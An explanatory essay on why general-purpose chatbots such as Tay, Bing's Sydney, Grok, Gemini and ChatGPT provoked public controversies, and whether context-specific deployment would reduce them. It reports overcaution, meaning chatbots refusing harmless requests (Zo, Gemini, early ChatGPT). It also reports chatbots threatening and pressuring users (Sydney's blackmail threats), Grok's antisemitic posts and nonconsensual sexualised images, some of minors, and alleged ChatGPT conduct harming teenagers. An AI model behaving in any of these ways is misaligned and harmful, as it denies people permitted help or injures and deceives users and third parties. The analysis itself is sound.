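# Why general-purpose chatbots cause public controversies over inappropriate output, and whether context-specific deployment reduces them

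## What makes a chatbot's reply inappropriate

A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a program that anyone can talk to about almost anything. The companies behind these programs have repeatedly faced public anger over replies that people found offensive, tasteless, preachy or politically slanted. One explanation is that each program applies a single standard of conduct to audiences whose standards conflict. Judging that explanation requires knowing what makes a reply inappropriate, which depends on more than its wording.

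The same reply can be appropriate from one chatbot and inappropriate from another. A comedian who asks a comedy-writing assistant for a crude joke about a man behind on his mortgage can use the result or ask for a better one. If a customer asks the help desk chatbot on a bank's website for the same joke and gets it, the joke comes from a mortgage lender, and the people who see the screenshot will include some who are behind on their payments. Most of them would think the bank shouldn't have made the joke, even though the customer asked for it and may have laughed. A reply giving a debt adviser's phone number, on the other hand, would be no use to the comedian but might be a kind answer from the bank.

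### Where a chatbot's manners come from

Both assistants start from a base model, a large neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A network that does this well has learned how bank clerks, comedians and internet trolls write, so it has no fixed way of behaving. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) points out that a line of text describing the speaker's moral character can be enough to make a language model write like a righteous person or like a psychopath.

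The developer then narrows the range, first by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of conversations of the kind the developer wants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. Raters working for the company compare replies to the same message and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the chatbot towards replies that the second model scores highly.

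Raters follow instructions, so their own taste may matter little. Leibo and colleagues liken them to a jury, which applies rules that someone else wrote. *Appropriateness is all you need!* (Kempt, Lavie and Nagel, 2023) describes the rules for LaMDA, a Google chatbot from 2022. Google's engineers tuned it to be sensible, specific and interesting. They also tuned it for "safety", which included avoiding "opinions likely to incite strong disagreement", although that is a rule of polite conversation. Companies have their own reasons for such rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as one of its three aims.

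The last influence is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's first message. A deployer (a company or community that builds a product on someone else's base model) can also write one. The system prompt is processed as the opening of every conversation, without changing the network itself. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its consumer chat apps. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has a one-sentence rule that allows cursing only if the person asks for it or curses a lot, and only sparingly even then. A comedy company could write an equally short rule that encourages cursing.

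A system prompt can also correct problems left by training. Anthropic found that its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become somewhat worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and it largely dealt with this by rewording the system prompt in its own chat app. However, Simon Willison noted on his weblog in September 2026 that Anthropic still does not publish crucial parts of these instructions. Broadly, fine-tuning and RLHF set a chatbot's default behavior, and the system prompt adjusts it for a particular product.

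### Appropriateness, norms and sanctions

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, define appropriateness by its function, which is to guide people by prescribing some conduct, dress and speech and ruling out other kinds. The standard belongs to a group, which maintains it by expressing approval and disapproval. Any word or act that does so is a sanction, whether it is a laugh or a complaint to the manager. A sanction can have an effect without reaching its target. If someone tells friends that the president behaved appallingly, the president will probably never hear it, but the friends learn something about how their circle thinks a president should behave. By the same reasoning, an angry post about a chatbot's reply is a sanction aimed mostly at other people who read it.

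In this vocabulary, a norm is behaviour that a customary pattern of sanctions encourages across a whole society, so that it binds even strangers. Families and friends have their own rules, which change with their shared history. In *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a seminar talk on the same work, Leibo (2025) explains that his team uses "norm" only for dealings between strangers and "appropriateness" as the umbrella term. Most chatbots interact with users as strangers do, except for companion chatbots, which aim to build a lasting personal relationship with the user.

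Breaking a norm can offend people even when the norm is arbitrary. Leibo's example is wearing hot pink to a funeral, where the colour itself does no damage but somebody will be furious. Similarly, a word becomes a slur because people treat it as one, whatever its literal meaning, and knowing this does not make it less offensive. But a group's approval does not make a practice good, since slave-holding societies considered slavery appropriate.

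People can state some norms as rules, such as not swearing, and a developer can easily copy those into a system prompt. Other norms are much harder to put in a prompt because nobody can state them exactly, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation or when a joke has gone on too long, although people notice when someone breaks them. Leibo and colleagues associate these norms with methods that alter the network itself, such as fine-tuning and RLHF.

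What a group approves of also varies with context, which Leibo and colleagues divide into three kinds:

- **Situation.** Talking out loud is fine in the street and rude in a cinema during the film. The listener's state matters too, and a difficult subject may have to wait if the other person is frightened or in pain.
- **Role.** A man may make a sour joke about his own father. A friend who agrees too heartily has overstepped, because the right to criticise belonged to the son.
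- **Culture.** "Men should protect women" passes for chivalry in one place and for discrimination in another. Even where it counts as discrimination, a fantasy-writing assistant can reasonably give the line to a medieval character.

The mortgage joke is inappropriate at the bank mainly because of the speaker's role, since a lender may not laugh at its debtors the way a comedian may. The bank can state in the system prompt that the chatbot works for a bank, but a general-purpose chatbot starts most conversations with far less context. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's rules, acknowledges that the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation". One obvious gap is the user's age, which OpenAI keeps adjusting for. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update to the *Model Spec* that August clarified which "relational interactions"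 are appropriate for teenagers.

### Three ways to fall short

Leibo and colleagues explain where standards come from. Kempt and colleagues focus more on classifying the ways a reply can fail to meet them, and distinguish three kinds of appropriateness.

*Technical-discursive* appropriateness covers the rules that make conversation possible, such as not contradicting yourself, giving reasons, and saying when you are unsure. A reply can follow all of these rules and still be deeply offensive. *Social* appropriateness covers the manners of a particular group, which Kempt and colleagues illustrate with greetings. Americans ask "how are you?" as part of saying hello, whereas Germans tend to ask when they want to know. Some subcultures greet their own members with words that outsiders would hear as slurs. *Moral* appropriateness covers what we would ask of any speaker anywhere, such as not demeaning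 people or exploiting their weaknesses. It also includes duties to speak up. Kempt and colleagues think it is wrong for a chatbot to let a user's racist remark pass, even if nobody from the insulted group is present. *Towards a Conversational Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024), a later journal article, uses the same three categories.

Kempt and colleagues hold that moral norms apply in every context. Leibo and colleagues doubt that people can identify such universal norms from within their own culture, because they feel a breach of its peculiar rules just as strongly as a breach of rules that everybody shares. If some replies are wrong for every audience, then matching chatbots to audiences will not make those replies acceptable. Leibo's theory can reach nearly the same conclusion, since almost all groups may happen to condemn the same thing, and his team would leave the fundamental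 ethical and legal safeguards with the base model's provider. Both accounts therefore allow for replies that no choice of context will excuse, though for different reasons.

### False replies and dangerous ones

A chatbot's accuracy is separate from its politeness. A bank's chatbot might courteously quote last year's interest rate, or it might rudely but accurately tell a customer that their overdraft comes from too many takeaway dinners. Under OpenAI's rules, which also separate the two, the model may change its tone based on hints in the conversation, but it should depart from truthfulness only when explicitly instructed to.

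Fiction makes it harder to judge when a false reply is inappropriate. A novelist may need a character who lies, and a chatbot that could not write falsehoods would be useless for that. But as Kempt and colleagues observe, asking for such a character's lies is almost the same as asking a chatbot to "lie to me about such-and-such", which could produce denial propaganda if the subject were the Holocaust. Because the user asked for a falsehood, the objection must be to the particular falsehood, and perhaps to where the text will go outside the conversation.

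OpenAI's commentary contrasts a dangerous request with a request for insults. If a user asks for help making a bomb, the model must refuse under a rule that neither users nor deployers can lift. If a user asks the chatbot to "roast" them, that is, to insult them for fun, the model should generally comply, even though it avoids abuse by default. Bomb instructions are dangerous however politely they are worded. The harm from an insult depends on what it means to the people who read it, so an insult between consenting adults may do none.

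However, context can also make a reply dangerous. In its prompt, Anthropic instructs Claude to give no specific numbers for diet or exercise to someone who shows signs of disordered eating. A daily calorie target is ordinary advice for most people, but it could lead to bodily harm for this user. A rough test of whether a reply is dangerous or just badly judged is whether the harm would remain if everybody approved of the reply. The harm from the calorie target would remain, while most of the trouble with the mortgage joke would disappear.

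### When refusing is the offence

People also take offence when a chatbot refuses to answer, though a developer might expect refusal to be safe. Kempt and colleagues report that ChatGPT, in its early months, would not say what religion the first Jewish president of the United States would have, even though the question contains the answer. They attribute the refusal to a blanket rule against commenting on presidents' personal features, and they call the general practice "milquetoasting", after a timid comic-strip character. They also imagine a user who mentions grieving for a grandmother, and a chatbot that ends the conversation to avoid producing something unsafe. That reply would contain nothing on a list of forbidden outputs, but we would still think badly of a person who behaved that way.

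Leibo and colleagues therefore give needless refusals the same weight as offensive replies. Developers now watch for them too, and use the term over-refusal for refusing a request that most people would find acceptable in its context. In its prompt, Anthropic tells Claude not to decline a request just because it is edgy, playful or uncomfortable. Whether a refusal counts as over-refusal depends on the context. If the bank's help desk politely declines to tell the mortgage joke, the customer may be disappointed, but few people would call the refusal inappropriate.

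### One model, many products

A chatbot's underlying model and the product the public uses can vary independently. People who complain that "one model" has to please the whole world often confuse the two. Leibo and colleagues don't object to a single model that can do everything. They want specialised products for the sake of appropriateness, not capability, and they imagine a tech-support app and a comedy app on one phone, both running on the same model.

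Anthropic's products and their underlying models do not match one to one. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one model, but Fable has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Those safeguards concern danger, but a company could also set different rules on manners for products that share a model. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) repeats the no-swearing rule for Opus 5 almost word for word, so two different models follow the same standard. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it passed questions on certain sensitive topics to Opus 5, so a single product used two models in those sessions, which made up fewer than 5% of the total on average.

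The arrangement critics have in mind is better called monolithic deployment, in which one product has a single persona and standard of conduct for all its audiences, whatever the underlying model. In context-specific deployment, a company or community offers a chatbot for a stated use or audience and sets its norms to suit. Most products fall between these extremes. Claude will swear a little with people who swear a lot, and OpenAI lets users adjust tone, depth and even point of view within its safety limits. But users who change nothing get the company's default behavior, which is also what other people see in screenshots of those users' conversations.

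How many of the public controversies arose because a chatbot followed one standard of conduct with audiences whose standards conflicted, and how many had another cause, such as faulty training or a careless change to a prompt? Where conflicting standards were the cause, does giving each use or audience a chatbot with its own norms reduce the number of controversies or only replace them with different ones?

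## Outputs that almost every audience rejected

Nearly everybody, including the companies, objected when a Microsoft chatbot answered in 2016 that the Holocaust "was made up" and when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler nine years later. The most notorious chatbot replies, like these, don't look like clashes between audiences with different preferences. Most such episodes had one or more of four causes: learning from hostile users, loss of the role that the developer assigned, deliberate choices by the developer, and weak safeguards.

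### Tay and the users who taught it

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American girl, and Microsoft billed it as an AI "with zero chill". Microsoft designed it to learn from the public, and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Tay's website: "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets".

Some Twitter users set out to teach Tay to be abusive, and within hours it was sending racist and sexist messages to other people. Many of these messages were users' own words, because Tay would repeat a sentence if told to. Outsiders never learned whether Microsoft had built in that ability or Tay had picked it up. Tay also gave offensive replies without being told what to say. For example, it denied the Holocaust when simply asked whether the Holocaust had happened.

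Microsoft took Tay offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group that had exploited a vulnerability. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reported that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologized and said Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users. But Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test a week after its launch. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police and then got stuck in a loop, and Microsoft withdrew it again.

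The attack only partly explains what Tay said. Microsoft had put a system that anyone could teach onto an open network. The company had foreseen some of the trouble, since Tay gave canned answers on certain subjects, such as Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014, but it had apparently not prepared one about the Holocaust.

Harvard's *Tay*, an essay on one of the university's websites, suggests that a narrower deployment might have saved the chatbot. The essay contrasts Tay's public with the crowd of contributors at Weathernews, a weather company, whose common purpose may have discouraged destructive behaviour. It proposes a different persona for Tay and a smaller crowd that wanted to advance AI research. This is a reasonable guess, but a small crowd would have helped mainly by keeping vandals out, which has little to do with fitting Tay's manners to an audience. Microsoft could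 also have stopped members of the public from changing how Tay behaved towards other users, which works for a general-purpose chatbot too. Most developers now train their chatbots in a way that keeps one user's conversation from immediately changing the model that the next user gets.

Microsoft seems to have modelled Tay on Xiaoice, a social chatbot it already ran in China. Xiaoice had held more than 40 million conversations since late 2014, apparently without a major incident. Like Tay, it had no narrower subject, so open-ended chat does not lead to scandal by itself. But the comparison is loose because the country, users and platforms all differed, and China's censorship affects both what people type to a chatbot and what the press reports about it. Twitter certainly added a crowd that enjoyed making Tay misbehave.

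Tay's successor, Zo, appeared in December 2016, first on the messaging app Kik. This time Microsoft relied heavily on blocking topics. Zo would not discuss the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, even when the mention was neutral, although it would discuss Christianity. In 2017 it nevertheless told a BuzzFeed News reporter, in a conversation about healthcare, that the Qur'an was violent. The journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin later complained that Zo was politically correct "to the worst possible extreme". Zo thus offended people both by insulting a religion and by refusing to discuss it. It lasted until 2019, which suggests that the filters, or the move to messaging apps, prevented a repeat of Tay's collapse.

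### Sydney and the forgotten role

The next Microsoft chatbot to embarrass the company publicly had a much clearer purpose. On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot was built on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Its system prompt described it as "the chat mode of Microsoft Bing search" and included an instruction not to reveal its internal code name, Sydney.

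Within days, the chatbot was threatening people. Marvin von Hagen, who had helped to expose its secret prompt, asked for its opinion of him. It searched the web, found his tweet about the prompt, and replied that its rules were more important than not harming him. It told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and ruin him. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, it said it loved him and insisted that he did not love his wife. It also argued with a user about a film's release date, claiming that the year was still 2022.

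Microsoft said that long sessions can "confuse" the underlying model, which then answers in a tone the company did not intend. This explanation is plausible, since the model has no fixed character, and a few opening lines about web search may have little influence after two hours of talk about love and secret wishes. But Microsoft had also been warned in November 2022, when a user complained on its support forum about a test version that had responded to a threat to report it by calling the user "either desperate or delusional".

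Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each session to five turns and had the chatbot end the conversation if someone asked about its feelings. It also rewrote the system prompt to make the chatbot leave arguments and refuse to discuss its own existence. The Sydney persona became much harder to reach, although some users still managed it. Many others were furious and called the product useless, and one enthusiast built a website called "Bring Sydney Back". Microsoft later raised the limit to 30 turns.

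The prompt assigned Sydney the role of a search assistant from the first day, but that didn't prevent offensive replies. Enforcing the role with a five-turn limit worked better. The limit is probably the best evidence among these episodes that a narrower deployment can prevent such replies, but it worked by cutting off the conversations in which Sydney slipped out of its role, not by finding an audience that approved of Sydney.

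The declarations of love are a partial exception, because whether people accept them depends on context. Users of companion services such as Character.AI often want a chatbot to talk that way, but a married man trying out a search engine does not. Outside fiction, it is difficult to think of a product whose users would want sincere-sounding threats, such as being told that it could ruin them.

### Grok and its developer's instructions

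xAI, Musk's AI company, launched Grok in 2023, promising "a rebellious streak". The company has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). Grok has its own app, but it also replies publicly on X, Musk's social network, where users can tag it under anyone's post.

In May 2025, Grok briefly answered unrelated questions on X by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory. xAI attributed the replies to an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. The company fixed the problem within hours, promised measures to make Grok more reliable, and began publishing its system prompts. Hardly any audience would have wanted these replies, since even a believer in the theory would have found them baffling after asking about something else.

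xAI had given a similar explanation three months earlier. Users had found a line in the prompt telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and one of the company's co-founders said that an employee had added it on their own initiative. If both accounts are accurate, the failure was one of supervision, because a single person could change what Grok told everybody and no one else checked the edit.

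The July episode is harder to blame on a rogue employee. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July 2025 he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. The published prompt now included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and treated a Jewish surname as a reason for suspicion. It also insulted Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, in obscene Polish. X deleted many of the posts, and by that evening Grok had stopped giving text replies.

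xAI apologised on 12 July with an unusually specific account. The fault, it said, lay in an update to code upstream of the bot, separate from the language model itself. The update had been live for 16 hours, coincidentally the same length of time as Tay. It had brought back old instructions to be "maximally based" (internet slang for being bluntly unconcerned with what others think) and not to worry about offending politically correct people. It had also restored an instruction to match the "tone, context and language" of X users, which made Grok liable to copy extremist views from the posts around it. The company removed the code and rebuilt the system. On 15 July it put the line about politically incorrect claims back into the prompt.

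By this account, the old instructions returned by accident, but someone at xAI had originally written them to produce a chatbot that offended people. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please", which shifts some of the blame to users. Users did provoke many of the posts, but Grok had been instructed to imitate its users.

The instruction to match tone and context told Grok to adapt to its surroundings, much as advocates of context-specific chatbots recommend. On X, those surroundings could be a thread full of antisemites, and Grok then copied the thread's tone in replies that the whole network could see. Adapting to context works badly when the context itself is bad, or when people outside it can see the result.

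A separate product for people who like crude humour might have contained some of the damage, because a bad edit to a small product's prompt reaches fewer people than one to the prompt behind every public reply on X. Grok once had an optional "fun mode" of roughly this kind, which xAI removed in December 2024. But the posts would still have been unacceptable to the people whose surnames they mocked, whatever mode the user had chosen.

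Conflicting standards did play a part earlier. Musk wanted changes because he and some users found Grok too progressive, while other users did not. xAI then adjusted its one chatbot to suit the first group, but it produced replies that most of that group presumably did not want either. Standards also differed between countries. A Turkish court ordered a block on Grok after it insulted President Erdoğan. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, but many Americans would regard it as ordinary political speech.

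In November 2025 Grok began flattering Musk absurdly, ranking him above the basketball player LeBron James for "holistic fitness". Musk blamed manipulative prompts. In August 2026 Grok again posted a series of offensive messages on X, as IBTimes UK reported in *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026).

### Grok's images and weak safeguards

The Grok episode with the most serious consequences came after xAI let all users generate and edit images in December 2025. Users on X found that they could reply to a stranger's photo with a short request, and Grok would publicly post a version showing the person in a bikini or transparent clothing. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. An analysis of 24 hours in early January 2026 estimated that Grok was producing 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour. A separate analysis of 20,000 images from the week after Christmas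 found that about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

At first Musk treated the trend as a joke. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026), he had Grok put his head on a picture of Ben Affleck in a bikini, and replied "perfect". As reports about children accumulated, he warned that people who made illegal images would face consequences.

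xAI restricted Grok's image tools in stages and left large gaps. On 9 January it stopped Grok from posting images in reply to users who did not pay, but everyone could still use X's editing button and the separate Grok app. Five days later the company announced that X users could no longer have Grok put real people in revealing clothing, but reporters found that some still could. In June, Grok was still producing sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people.

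Governments with very different views on sexual material reacted in much the same way. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January and restored access within weeks. Malaysia and the Philippines did so after the company had added safeguards or promised to remove certain tools. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. French prosecutors, who were already investigating X, widened their inquiry to cover the deepfakes and searched the company's Paris offices in February. Ireland's data protection regulator began an inquiry the same month, and in June Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law. Indonesia restricts pornography far more tightly than France does, but the Indonesian minister objected specifically to the lack of consent, which she called a violation of human rights and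 dignity.

*States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes the consumer-protection suits that Virginia and Oregon filed on 23 November 2026. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". Some of its evidence comes from the prompts that xAI began publishing after the May 2025 episode. According to the complaint, these included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply that someone is underage. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. It also argues that restricting the tool to paying users made the abuse profitable without stopping it.

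Oregon's suit accuses the companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety features and failing to disclose known risks (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). New Mexico sued on 1 December, also under its consumer-protection laws (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). Its 83-page complaint names Musk personally. The state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of New Mexicans, adults and children, without their consent (MadRobot, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images*). It also says that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the companies, but its announcement does not say when (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok*). New Mexico is asking for $5,000 per wilful violation.

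The states have yet to prove any of this. SpaceXSI says that the people responsible deliberately broke its terms of service and worked hard to get around its safeguards, and that it promptly tightened those safeguards. It has sued one user, and Techdirt reports several arrests, some of which began with reports from X. Both sides can be partly right, since a user who requests an illegal image is guilty whatever the safeguards, but a company can still be at fault for making the request so easy.

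xAI and the states also disagree about the cause. xAI says that criminals defeated imperfect safeguards, while the states say that the company chose to leave them weak. Virginia's best argument is that most major developers had designed their products to be unable to produce sexualised images, precisely to avoid this kind of abuse. If that is right, xAI knew of a workable precaution and did without it. Grok's image tool also had a "spicy" mode that allowed nudity, and xAI had long advertised that Grok would answer requests that other systems rejected. The marketing makes it hard to believe that the output was purely accidental, but it doesn't show that anyone at xAI intended the images of children.

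### People who never chose the product

A narrower deployment would have done little for the people in these pictures. Even if xAI had confined the image tool to an adults-only app where every user had agreed to see sexual material and approved of the output, the woman in the photo would still not have consented to how her image was used.

Something close to this experiment took place with Grok's separate app and website, where results did not appear automatically on X. They produced far more graphic material than the public replies did. Taking the images out of the public feed reduces the number of people who see them and perhaps the number who complain, but the person depicted still has no say.

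Context still matters here, because the same kind of image can be acceptable if the person pictured consented to it. If a clothes shop offers a tool that shows customers how they would look in a bikini, a woman who uploads her own photo gets roughly the image that Grok made of strangers, but nobody has reason to object because she requested it herself. A developer that wants to allow the shop's use therefore has to establish whose photo it is, which is harder than asking users what kind of chatbot they prefer. No such permission would make a sexualised image of a child acceptable.

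Written replies can harm outsiders in the same way. During the July 2025 episode, users had Grok write graphic fantasies about raping Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer, who said he was considering legal action. That September, Grok falsely named a Canadian man as the killer of the activist Charlie Kirk, and the man deleted his social media account because of the harassment that followed. A reply may affect people outside its audience, which limits what matching chatbots to audiences can achieve.

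### Bad engineering or divided audiences

There is a good case that these were ordinary failures of engineering and judgement. Microsoft could have kept strangers from teaching Tay and could have tested Bing's chatbot in longer conversations. xAI could have required a second person to approve changes to the prompt and blocked sexualised edits of real people before releasing the editor. A company can take all of these precautions with a general-purpose chatbot, and none requires it to favour one audience over another.

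Every one of these outputs had admirers, which a defender of the conflicting-audiences explanation might cite as support, but only one group of admirers wanted something that a company could have provided separately without wronging anyone. Twitter trolls enjoyed Tay because it embarrassed Microsoft and upset other people, and they would have lost interest in a private version that upset nobody. Thousands of users requested images of strangers, but they had no right to those images, and no deployment could properly provide them. Some people missed Sydney, and a company could have offered it to them separately, but only if the threats stayed inside a game that the user had agreed to play.

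The cases are not enough to estimate what share of all controversies had such causes. Famous failures are a skewed sample, partly because rare but spectacular replies attract publicity, and a reply that nearly everyone condemns is more likely to become famous than one that divides opinion.

Disagreement between users is clearer in what the companies did before and after the scandals. Microsoft's ban on certain topics kept Zo out of some arguments but also stopped people from mentioning the Torah. Its five-turn limit restrained Sydney but angered users who had enjoyed long conversations. Musk began changing Grok to satisfy people who thought its politics were slanted. Most of these users wanted something reasonable, but giving it to them would have made the chatbot worse for someone else.

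## Outputs that some audiences wanted and others rejected

Google had this difficulty in February 2024, after it gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to draw people. Users soon shared pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini also seemed to refuse requests for white people. About three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

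### Gemini and the default face

The next day, Google published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, in which senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning made no exception for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as a historical scene. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests as if they were sensitive. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted it to refuse to create images of any particular group.

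Almost anyone who asks for a picture of Nazi soldiers wants it to be historically accurate, so Gemini's inaccurate images weren't a compromise between audiences. The request already contained the context Gemini needed, and Google could fix the problem without building a separate product for historians. Exceptions would also be easy to handle, since a director who wanted a mixed cast for a Viking musical could ask for one.

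Everyday requests are harder, because the user hasn't said what the people should look like. Google said it wanted variety because its "users come from all over the world", a reason that follows from offering one product to everybody. Users in Lagos and Oslo who ask for a football team probably imagine different faces, and a mixed team may match neither. Some people want variety anyway, because a generator that always draws the same sort of doctor repeats a stereotype. Others take unrequested variety as a political message, and making the Vikings historically accurate would not have settled that disagreement. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described the images as "often downplaying or even ignoring White people".

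### Meta's rules for children

Some adults want a chatbot to flirt with them, but almost nobody thinks it should flirt with a child. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children (*Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, carried by Dawn, 2025). A chatbot could comment on a child's attractiveness, but it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules were in a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

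Meta confirmed the document was authentic and removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and said Meta's policies prohibited sexualised roleplay between adults and minors. He admitted that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta declined to release the revised rules. Later that month, 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to demand that they stop harming children. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) cites the Meta document as one reason for the letter.

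These rules dealt with children explicitly and even set a threshold at age 13, so they were not a single standard that Meta had written for adults and carelessly applied to everyone. Meta had written norms for children as a separate audience and got them badly wrong. Adults forbid such conversations because a child is in no position to judge what is going on, so a child's enjoyment of one does not show that children have a standard of their own that a company should respect.

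### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI tried to separate the two audiences. It had kept ChatGPT away from explicit material since launch, but in October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it would let verified adults use the chatbot for erotica. Critics immediately attacked the plan. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported his reply. According to TechSpot, he also promised that the mode would not turn ChatGPT into a porn generator.

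OpenAI planned to release the adult mode in the first quarter of 2026. It delayed the mode twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company said it was concentrating on other products. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that it also wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September 2026 the mode still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

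The plan would have given one group of users different norms within the same product. OpenAI never launched it, so nobody knows whether it would have satisfied both adult users and everyone else. But the announcement alone started a controversy, and only some of the possible objections have a technical answer. If people worry that children will get in, OpenAI can try to estimate users' ages more accurately. Other people think that a company used by schools and offices shouldn't sell erotica, even to adults who ask for it. Keeping the audiences apart doesn't satisfy them, because they object to conversations they would never see.

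### The states' case against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the states say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, which won users' trust. They allege that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Arizona says that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraged them from sharing it with their parents or friends.

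The states sued under consumer-protection laws because they also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about this. Florida had done so in June, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks, Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports. In the October suits, the states seek changes to ChatGPT, damages and civil penalties. Their complaints extend beyond chat to break-ins by OpenAI's autonomous agents, and they also seek limits on AI models that can improve themselves.

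OpenAI replied that ChatGPT already has protections for young people (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). ChatGPT is meant for people aged 13 and over, and those under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian. The version for teenagers has safeguards to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit material. OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. It wants states to pursue industry-wide policies, not policies for one company.

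These figures don't rule out the most serious allegations. The average could be low even if a small number of teenagers talk to ChatGPT for hours every night, and those teenagers are the most likely to treat it as a confidant. The states' examples of harm, though, don't show how often it happens.

Most of the allegations have little to do with conflicting tastes. Dangerous medical advice can injure a patient who welcomed it, and a parent in any state would object to a chatbot that coached a child in self-harm. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) calls the suits a coordinated bipartisan effort, which is consistent with Republicans and Democrats sharing the standard they accuse OpenAI of breaking.

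An adult may reasonably like a chatbot that is warm and rarely argues, but the same warmth could lead a lonely 14-year-old to confide in ChatGPT instead of a parent. If OpenAI made ChatGPT less warm towards everyone to protect the teenager, the adult would lose something they like.

### Refusing too much

A company can avoid some scandals by making its chatbot refuse more often, but people resent that as well. Kempt and colleagues reported that ChatGPT refused to name the religion of the first Jewish president, a refusal that helped no audience.

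In Kempt and colleagues' other main example, which is harder, a user asks for an account of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, told by a believer in the QAnon conspiracy theory. The user may need a convincing radical for a book that condemns the attack, or may want a post that glorifies it. Either user could type the same words and receive the same text, and a story that works well in the book would probably also be effective propaganda.

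If the developer has the chatbot refuse, the novelist loses a legitimate tool. Answering every mention of 6 January with a stock paragraph would be no better, because it would ignore the novelist's request. The developer could have the chatbot ask what the story is for, but the propagandist can claim to be a novelist. Kempt and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose chatbot may have to remain somewhat dangerous to avoid failing on too many subjects.

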